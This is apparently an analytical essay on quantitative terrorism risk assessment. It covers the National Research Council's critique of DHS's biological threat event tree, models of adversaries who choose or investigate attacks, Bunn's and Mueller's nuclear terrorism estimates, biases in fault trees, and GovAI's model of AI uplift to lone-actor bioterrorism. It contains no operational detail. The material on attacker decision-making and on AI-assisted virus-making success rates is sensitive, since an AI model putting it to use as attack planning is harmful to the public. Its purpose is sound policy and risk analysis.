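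One of the National Research Council committee's main objections was that DHS reported risks only as shares. DHS's analysts had divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents and left that total out of the report. In the committee's hypothetical example, a programme of detectors and quarantine that cut the deaths from every agent to a third would not change any figure in the assessment. The figures would also stay the same if better technology tripled the danger from every agent, so results in this form cannot show a general uplift.

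DHS answered that it had explained the division to the committee, that its customers in the White House wanted relative risk, and that removing the division would take the push of a button. DHS may well have explained the procedure, but readers still can't check the results without knowing the total they were divided by.

The committee also thought the assessment was more complex than the evidence justified. It objected to a model of how disease spreads, which needed data that did not exist for many of the pathogens. DHS replied that the committee had examined a model proposed for 2008, and that in 2006 DHS had used this type of model only for the six contagious agents. The committee also wanted DHS to merge some stages of the tree and drop the first. The first stage distinguished between types of terrorist group, and many later probabilities depended on that distinction. Dropping the stage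 would have removed the distinction unless analysts moved it to another stage.

The committee also criticized the 500 recalculations. It showed that the spread around a specialist's probability makes no difference to the overall distribution of deaths. If the probability of a branch is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal odds, terrorists will take that branch 20 per cent of the time, just as if the specialist had said 0.2. DHS replied that the spread showed decision-makers how uncertain the ranking was, and that without it they would have accepted a ranked list as sound.

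Shared causes are another reason to keep the spread. The committee's shortcut works along a whole path only if the uncertainties at different stages are independent. If ten successive branches depend on the same unknown skill, and their probabilities are equally likely to be all 0.1 or all 0.3, the chance of passing them all is about 29 times the product of the averages. DHS's analysts sampled each distribution independently, so their 500 runs would have missed this effect too.

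### The attacker's choice as input or output

The National Research Council committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like storms or equipment failures. The committee argued that for decisions this complex, analysts should calculate how likely terrorists are to take each option, making that probability "an output of analysis, not an input". It pointed out that if scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than anyone had thought, the expected deaths in the assessment would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not.

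An invented example shows how much this can matter. Specialists estimate a 70 per cent chance that terrorists will use agent X, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 30 per cent chance that they will use agent Y, which would kill 2,000. The government can afford only one vaccine, and each would prevent 90 per cent of deaths from its agent. If the probabilities are fixed, the vaccine against X saves 630 lives on average and the vaccine against Y saves 540, so the government buys the first. But suppose the terrorists see which vaccine the government has bought and use whichever agent will kill more people. With no vaccine, they would use Y and kill 2,000 people. The vaccine against X would save nobody, because they would still use Y, while the vaccine against Y would save 1,000 lives by making them switch to X.

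In its chapter on remedies, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three ways to calculate terrorists' choices. The first keeps much of the existing tree but turns each terrorist decision into a decision node, where the terrorist takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. Chance events and US actions, which the terrorist can't control, keep their probabilities.

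The second is a three-step optimisation. The government chooses its defences, the attackers observe them and choose the most damaging attack, and the government then uses those defences to limit the damage. The solution is the set of defences that minimises the damage in the worst case.

The third uses game theory and allows for uncertainty about the damage. A computer generates many possible tables of losses, solves the game for each and counts how often each choice is best. If two attacks would do nearly equal damage on average, each will be the best choice in many tables, so the analyst will not overlook either. The committee acknowledged that perhaps none of the three would be enough alone. It also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists.

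Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, developed the idea further with two colleagues at West Point. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) describes a model in which the government prepares, terrorists attack and the government responds. They found that modelling the attacker as intelligent changes the ranking of the risks. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) presented the study as evidence that the standard method may not capture an attacker's intent. In the vaccine example, X has the higher expected deaths with fixed probabilities, 700 against 600, but the ranking changes if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and so uses only Y. Parnell and colleagues used illustrative data, so their result does not establish that DHS had ranked the real agents wrongly. Ezell and Collins (2010), who defended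 DHS's approach, published a response in the same journal.

### DHS's defence

According to DHS, the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could do this. If they can, a single probability can represent an intelligent adversary's decision, just as it can represent anything else an analyst is uncertain about. The committee's draft had stated that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", but the final report changed this to "does not properly model" them.

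DHS also doubted that terrorists could find the most damaging option. The US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, even with models it had developed over a decade. Terrorists choose according to the consequences they expect, and DHS had no data on those expectations. In the vaccine example, terrorists who wrongly believe that X is deadlier will use X, and the vaccine against Y will save nobody. An analyst who calculates the attacker's choice therefore still needs an input for what the attacker wants and believes.

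As further support, DHS cited a simpler scoring method, run alongside the event tree, that confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. The agreement gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both methods could rest on the same mistaken judgements about terrorists.

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt made the general case for event trees in a note that DHS attached to its reply. They published the argument in *Risk Analysis* in 2010 with three colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the person giving it knows, and that analysts can estimate the chance of an attack given current defences and intelligence, then re-estimate it when the defences change. They suggested starting with relative judgements, because judging a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one is easier than estimating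 the probability of either.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt saw the event tree as a way to break down a huge range of possible attacks, and they accepted that analysts should also use decision trees, game theory and simulations. Von Winterfeldt had used a decision tree to study shoulder-fired missiles, because it could include the effect of airliner countermeasures in deterring some attackers. The main difficulty with re-estimating an event tree's probabilities for each defence is the number of estimates needed. A government comparing a hundred possible defences needs a hundred new sets of probabilities, whereas a model that calculates the attacker's choice produces them automatically.

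The two also polled seven risk specialists. Five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods exclusively and wanted to supplement them. The specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment, so their answers support the method in general more than DHS's use of it.

### Attackers who investigate before they choose

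Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, rejected the claim that conditional probabilities work for terrorists as they do for machines. Terrorists, unlike reactors, can investigate their options before they act, and they may also learn of the government's analysis. If they then avoid the attacks the government considers most likely, its ranking becomes wrong. If they instead choose whichever attacks it considers easiest, a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

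One of their examples shows that keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. Attackers can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can concentrate its defences on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split them between the two, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Judging by the success rates, attackers will choose B, so the government should concentrate on B.

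But suppose that attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, and then they use it. Otherwise they switch to A and succeed 30 per cent of the time. The better defence is now to cover both plans:

| Defence | Expected lives saved if attackers simply choose B | Expected lives saved if attackers first find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 0 | 108,000 |
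| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Divide between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The government's estimates of 30 and 60 per cent are correct in both columns. It goes wrong in the second column because it assumes that attackers will know no more than it does when they choose a plan. The research also raises the attackers' overall chance of success from 60 to 72 per cent, although neither plan has become easier to carry out. As in the office break-in, AI could provide this kind of uplift just by helping attackers choose a better plan. A test of how well attackers carry out either plan would not detect this uplift.

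Brown and Cox suggest that still better information could reduce the threat, because attackers who can investigate both plans will call off the attack if neither would work. This lowers the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent. But every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72 per cent, which is higher than with no research.

Because a government rarely knows what attackers can find out, Brown and Cox advise it to consider every possibility consistent with its knowledge and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, the chance that attackers will use plan A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what they can investigate. Concentrating the defences on plan B leaves between 60,000 and 342,000 expected deaths across the three cases, while dividing them leaves between 120,000 and 144,000. Dividing them results in more expected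 deaths if attackers learn nothing, but far fewer if they learn a lot.

Averages over different kinds of attackers can mislead the government too. In another of the critics' invented cases, type B attacks are easier than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but the overall success rates suggest the opposite. Elite attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of their type A attacks and 91 per cent of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 and 10 per cent. Because elite attackers made most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attacks, the overall success rate was 46 per cent for type A and only 11 per cent for type B. If the government responded by strengthening its defences against type A, it would push attackers towards type B. Analysts can avoid this error by separating the types of attacker, as DHS did in the first stage of its tree,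 but only if they know which differences between attackers matter.

Ezell and Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are right, but a counterexample does not show how often the method leads to bad decisions or whether it did so in 2006.

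The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict what adversaries will do. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, whose standards required 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox responded by quoting an evaluation of that system, which found that a simple model relying largely on recent events could come close to the standard, but that a model based only on the recent past would miss every new outbreak of conflict. A large biological attack would also break with the recent past, so a high overall score is weak evidence about whether experts could foresee one.

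### Which objections apply to attack trees

The committee's objection that attackers' choices should not be inputs applies to trees that assign fixed probabilities to those choices. If an analyst instead selects the cheapest option at each OR node, or the one most likely to succeed, the choice is an output and can be recalculated whenever a defence changes a leaf's value. DHS's counter-argument then applies, because the method assumes that attackers know which option is best.

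A chain does not represent terrorists' choices. Its builder selects the attack to model and usually estimates the number of attempts separately. Both depend on what terrorists decide, so fixing them in advance raises the same problem as fixing a branch probability. For example, if a new defence blocks the modelled attack, the chain gives a lower risk even if the attackers would switch to another attack.

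The problem in Brown and Cox's example of attackers who investigate first affects attack trees as well as event trees. Taking the higher probability at an OR node gives 60 per cent for plans A and B, but attackers who can investigate B succeed 72 per cent of the time. The analyst has to include the investigation in the model to get the right answer. Averages over different attackers, shared causes and more detail than the data support can distort any model that multiplies probabilities. Hiding the total risk is a reporting fault unrelated to the type of tree.

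### The assessment after 2008

DHS kept the event tree for its 2008 assessment. It continued to report relative risk, using an improved method that Pollock had helped develop, and added effects on the economy, agriculture and the environment. It also planned to ask specialists about the choice of agent and target in both orders, since terrorists might choose either first. DHS budgeted for research into decision-analysis methods from the 2009 financial year. In 2011, however, Brown and Cox wrote that DHS was still promoting expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of models of how attackers decide. They also wrote that DHS required grant applicants to submit tables of threat against consequence.

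Other researchers have looked for methods between the two positions. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues still rely on expert judgement, but they ask experts for several simpler judgements about an adversary and calculate the probability of each action from them, using a model of how the adversary reasons. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) describes a method in which defenders minimise their expected costs but attackers need not make the best choice, which addresses one of DHS's complaints about the committee's alternatives. The dispute has also extended to nuclear security. *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, by Reinhardt and Jha, critically surveys the objections to using reactor-safety methods for deliberate attacks, including that these methods assume independent inputs and an unchanging threat.

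## Nuclear terrorism estimates and the psychology of filling in a tree

The specialists who filled in DHS's event tree had few past biological attacks to learn from, and people who estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism have no past cases at all, so their numbers depend almost entirely on judgement. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the annual probability ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. Two well-known estimates use little more than multiplication, which lets readers see where the disagreement comes from.

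### Twenty-nine per cent in ten years

The higher estimate comes from Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. In the article's worked example, two terrorist groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30 per cent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. Every attempt takes one of four routes:

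| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquiring a weapon or material | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to a 20 per cent chance that an attempt yields a weapon or the material. A group that succeeds has a 40 per cent chance of getting a working bomb, and a group with a working bomb has a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a nuclear explosion is 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years.

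Bunn calls these values one plausible set, and the evidence for them is uneven. Three to six known attempts in 15 years would suggest a rate of 10 to 20 per cent per group per year. Bunn used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower rates, the ten-year figure would be between 11 and 21 per cent. Bunn knew of no evidence that terrorists had ever asked a state for a bomb, but his example assumes that a fifth of attempts take that route.

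The National Research Council committee's objection that attackers' choices should not be inputs also applies to the shares in the table. Bunn expects terrorists to choose the method they think most likely to work. If every attempt relied on an insider, the best route in the table, the ten-year figure would be 41 per cent.

Bunn wanted the model mainly for comparing policies. Better security at nuclear sites might halve the success rate of thefts, cut that of black-market purchases by 40 per cent and discourage a fifth of attempts. The ten-year probability would then fall to 14 per cent. A second example, in which counterterrorism removes 20 per cent of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 per cent, contains an error. Bunn reports that the ten-year probability falls to 9.4 per cent, but the calculation applies the 40 per cent cut to the yearly probability of 3.4 per cent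 instead of the 5.6 per cent chance per attempt. The correct result is 15 per cent, which makes counterterrorism slightly less effective than site security instead of clearly more effective.

### One in a million, or one in three billion

The political scientist John Mueller, who devoted part of a 2009 book to the "atomic terrorist", arrived at far lower figures. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, examines the route that most experts find most plausible, in which terrorists obtain the material and build a bomb themselves. They would have to corrupt insiders, move the material across borders, recruit a skilled and loyal team, work in secret for months and smuggle the bomb into the target country.

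Mueller counts 20 obstacles. If terrorists have a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, which Mueller considers heavily biased in their favour, their chance of overcoming all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or just under one in a million. If they have a one-in-three chance at each, their overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

These are probabilities per attempt, although Downes and Hobbs list the lower one as annual. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, the higher one gives a probability of about 1 in 175,000 over ten years. Bunn's ten-year estimate of 29 per cent is about 50,000 times as high.

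### Where the gap comes from

Bunn's estimate is higher than Mueller's because Bunn multiplies three numbers and Mueller multiplies 20, not because Bunn gives terrorists better odds at a typical step. An attempt in Bunn's model has to pass three steps, with chances of 20, 40 and 70 per cent, which multiply to 5.6 per cent. Three steps at Mueller's 50 per cent would give 12.5 per cent, more than twice as much. To reach 5.6 per cent in 20 equal steps, terrorists would need an 87 per cent chance at each one.

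The two also disagree about the facts. Bunn cites a US government study that found a small group with a modest workshop could potentially make a crude bomb. Mueller quotes two Swiss physicists who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". But if Bunn had put the chance of building a working bomb at 1 per cent instead of 40, his ten-year figure would still have been 0.8 per cent, more than a thousand times Mueller's more generous estimate.

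A larger part of the explanation is that a group that passes one step is more likely to pass the next. Bunn defines the later probabilities for groups that have already passed the earlier steps. Mueller assigns the same probability to the first and twentieth obstacles, although a group that has passed 19 of them must be unusually capable, well funded or lucky. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred comes from a group that passes each obstacle 90 per cent of the time, and that the other groups pass each one slightly less than half the time, so that the average at the first obstacle is still 50 per cent. An attempt then has about a 1 in 820 chance of success, and nearly all the successes come from the capable group.

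Repeated attempts matter much less, raising Bunn's figure about fivefold, from 5.6 to 29 per cent. Mueller's calculation leaves out bombs given by a state and thefts of finished bombs, but he considers these routes even less likely to work, so including them would not close the gap either. Having more than one way past each obstacle on the list could matter a great deal, however. If terrorists had two independent ways past every obstacle, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, they would pass each obstacle 75 per cent of the time and all 20 about once in 315 attempts.

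The same assistance would also produce very different uplift in the two models. If it raised the chance of success at every step by a fifth, Mueller's higher figure would rise 38-fold, to about 1 in 27,000. Bunn's would rise by a factor of 1.7, from 5.6 to 9.7 per cent.

### Why a car won't start

Anyone who draws a tree also has to decide which branches to include. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice missing branches. They described the experiment again in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

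The researchers showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

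If those with a pruned tree had allowed for what was missing, their share for "all other problems" would have equalled the full-tree group's share for that branch plus its shares for the missing ones. It was far smaller. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average:

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
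|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students in the first pruned group moved only 16 per cent of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", and those in the second moved 28 per cent. The rest went to the branches they could still see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which slightly overstates the similarity, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still failed to move more than half of the missing share.

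Because the answers had to add up to 100, this experiment measured only the relative importance of the branches. A second experiment found the same pattern, and people with a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. An analyst who forgets a route to an attack may therefore underestimate the total, even if the tree has a box for "other routes".

Later studies confirmed the bias and looked for its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people struggle to think of causes they can't see, are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the important causes. The first explained most of the bias and the second some of it, but they found no support for the third. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less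 biased but still did not adjust fully, much like the mechanics.

### Whole plots and lists of parts

People can overestimate the chance that every event in a long sequence will happen when they judge the sequence as a whole. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row than on drawing one. The seven came from a bag in which 90 per cent were red, with each marble put back after it was drawn, and the one came from a bag in which half were red. The first bet wins 48 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. People seem to start from the 90 per cent and adjust too little for the number of draws.

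A plausible story can make the error worse. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. A detailed account of a terrorist plot could mislead its readers in the same way.

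Breaking a plot into steps guards against this, but the way the steps are divided can also change people's estimates. *Fault trees* also reported that people gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two. Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people attributed 58 per cent of American deaths to natural causes when asked about the whole category. When asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, they gave shares that totalled 73 per cent. The true figure was about 92 per cent, so asking about the causes separately improved the estimate. But Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category can lower people's estimates for it.

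Mueller's 20 obstacles are in effect a list of ways for a plot to fail. Listing them separately should make failure seem more likely, just as listing 20 ways to get a bomb should make success seem more likely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance of passing each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning it. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction market prices implied about 75 per cent.

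Trump's nomination doesn't by itself show that 2 per cent was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The 25 per cent is better evidence of a mistake, since a candidate who has already won four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors. First, people multiply probabilities without conditioning each on success at the earlier stages, and even those who try to do so rarely change their minds as much as they would if they had seen those successes happen. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so Silver's last stage was never needed. Third, people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

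Research on judgement gives the third claim mixed support. Slovic and colleagues report that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which suggests a pull towards the middle. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), a report on Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts, gives test results that indicate many answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent. Some of those experts may have meant only that they did not know. But in another experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people readily gave extreme odds. When they put the odds that an answer was right at 100 to 1, it was right only 73 per cent of the time.

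Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, and called one estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work an "absolutely ridiculous" example. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that all its probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that no other route to revival was nearly as likely. He conceded that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which the early steps have succeeded. As an example, one commenter said that if preservation went well against the odds, the most likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too.

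Kaufman also defended the method in general, noting that businesses routinely estimate the share of people who will pass each step on the way to a purchase and multiply the shares. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used such calculations all the time. These are fair points against banning the method, but businesses can measure these shares and tournament forecasters find out who was right, while Bunn and Mueller had no such feedback.

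### Errors in both directions

People introduce errors into these estimates when they supply the numbers and draw the branches, and these errors do not all bias the result in the same direction.

| Error | Effect on the estimated chance of an attack | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a long plot as a whole | Too high | Estimate the steps separately |
| Ignoring what success at earlier steps reveals | Too low | Ask about a group that has already passed those steps |
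| Giving easy steps middling probabilities | Too low | Merge easy steps, and compare the product with a direct estimate |
| Leaving out a route | Too low | Have people list routes before they see the tree |
| Leaving out an obstacle | Too high | Have people list obstacles before they see the tree |
| Splitting one route into many branches | Too high | Estimate the route's total first, then divide it |

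*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternatives can make an outcome look too likely if the analyst slightly overestimates each one. These errors do not compound as they do across successive steps. If an analyst overestimates each of ten mutually exclusive routes by a quarter, the total is also a quarter too high, whereas underestimating each of ten successive steps by a quarter makes the result about one-eighteenth of what it should be.

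The most useful correction is probably to ask experts for the same quantity in more than one way. An expert who gives a well-funded group a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each of 20 obstacles may also believe that the group would succeed once in a hundred attempts. The two answers differ by a factor of about 10,000, and the expert has to decide which to change. Kaufman found a similar problem in the first version of the cryonics estimate, which had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

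Conditional questions, which DHS's specialists struggled to answer, are harder to fix by changing the procedure. It may help to describe the money, skills and people of a group that has reached a given step before asking about the next one. Training in the use of probabilities helps only a little. Slovic and colleagues gave one set of participants a 20-minute lecture on odds and overconfidence, but these participants were still right only 83 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. Experts have the same problem. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and none of the ranges contained it. The same weaknesses could affect any panel that supplies numbers for a model of AI misuse, including SaferAI's.

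No procedure can add a route that no expert thinks of. Downes and Hobbs go further and argue that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading because no meaningful measurement is possible. They would use models to find out where experts disagree and what to study next. Bunn makes a similar case for the model and invites readers who dispute its numbers to put in their own.

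## GovAI's model of bioterrorism by lone actors

Bunn's nuclear model multiplies a handful of conditional probabilities. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) builds a similar chain for biological attacks, then changes some of its numbers to represent help from AI. Righetti estimates that such help could raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

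The model covers only attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five, makes and releases a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

### Six parameters

The chain has six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × technical success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

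Righetti divides the people into three groups by education. The arrows show the values that change in the main AI scenario:

| Parameter | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
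| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

"Science graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and enough money for the equipment. Technical success is the chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory, without police interference. Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection. People "try" if they spend at least a month of the year working towards an epidemic. The last two factors are the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people, and the average number of deaths if it does.

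Righetti's summary table wrongly labels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The detailed chapter gives the same figures as success rates. The summary also gives 33 per cent for the two less qualified groups, but the detailed results give 26 per cent.

The evidence is much better for some parameters than for others. Degree statistics give a fair idea of how many people belong to each group, and natural pandemics show how many people an epidemic might kill. The chance of technical success is more contested. An earlier panel of 12 experts put it at 0 to 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled individuals, while the answers to a larger survey implied about 1 per cent for science graduates and 11 per cent for biologists.

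Righetti estimated intent from comparable crimes. Past attempts to obtain biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year, and plots to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1 per million adults. The 20 per cent chance of an epidemic comes from three rougher judgements, which multiply to 16 per cent. They are a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design would be suitable, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so readers can't check this parameter as closely as the others.

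### Why the central figures do not multiply to the totals

Righetti drew 100,000 sets of values from the parameters' ranges and calculated the chain for each set. The results, with 90 per cent ranges, are:

| Result | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the technical and operational ability | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
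| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Multiplying the central values in the parameter table gives annual chances of 0.16 and 1.14 per cent, close to the simulated ones. But a 0.15 per cent annual chance of 2.5 million deaths implies an average of 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 2,000.

This is because 2.5 million is a mean and 2,000 is a median. Righetti models deaths per epidemic with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very large values, and a 90 per cent range of 100,000 to 10 million. Its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Using the median gives 1,500 deaths a year, much nearer the reported figure.

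A government or company weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents needs the mean, which includes the small chance that the true risk is very high. If the results are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using the medians. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, the added deaths are valued at more than $400 billion a year instead of about $100 billion.

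The overlap between the two ranges for the annual chance doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty is about quantities that appear in both calculations, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. If that number is ten times higher than Righetti thinks, both results should be ten times higher, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### What changes with AI

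The main scenario assumes that, in a controlled trial, AI systems raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. It also assumes that they help graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in a 2023 study. Righetti assumes no new safeguards because the purpose is to estimate their value.

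Only one of the changes in the parameter table comes directly from the trial. Making the changes one at a time, with the central values, shows how much each adds:

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic after the change |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' technical success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' technical success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' technical success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
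| Twice as many science graduates and others try | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for less than a third of the total increase. The rest depends on judgements about people who were not in the trial and about how many people would attempt an attack.

Intent makes the largest difference in this sequence, although no capability test measures it. Righetti argues that more people will try if they know that AI has greatly improved their chances. This is plausible, and a model that left it out could badly underestimate the risk, but the doubling is a guess. The analyst has to change intent by hand here, whereas in Jürgenson and Willemson's model the attacker's decision depends on expected profit, so a higher chance of success changes it automatically.

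The effect of the doubling also depends on what else changes. At the baseline levels of ability, it would raise the annual chance only from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent. Righetti found the same interaction in a separate test on science graduates. Raising their technical success rate to 10 per cent alone left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one per million alone left expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000.

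The planning test, however, doesn't change any number in the chain. At baseline, the few graduates who can make a virus are probably unusually capable, so Righetti assumes they are more likely than ordinary graduates to avoid detection. With AI, many people who are less capable also succeed in the laboratory, which should lower the group's average chance of avoiding detection. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning cancels this out. The scenario therefore can't show how much risk would remain if an AI system passed the laboratory test but failed the planning test.

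A more extreme scenario adds help with finding a virus likely to cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30 per cent and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The annual chance then rises only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

### From a trial result to a parameter

In the scenario's hypothetical trial, 100 science graduates get three months, a basic laboratory, $100,000 and a reward for success. One group has the best AI models available, without the usual refusals, while the other has the internet and models about as good as the best of 2023. If the first group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, Righetti adds 10 points to the 1 per cent baseline and gets 11 per cent.

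This addition assumes that would-be attackers gain as much as the participants, and Righetti's own figures on persistence cast doubt on that. Of the people who put in one month of effort, Righetti expects 32 per cent to last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. In the larger survey, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. Combining these chances with the persistence figures gives an average of about 1 per cent, the model's baseline, which is low partly because most people give up early.

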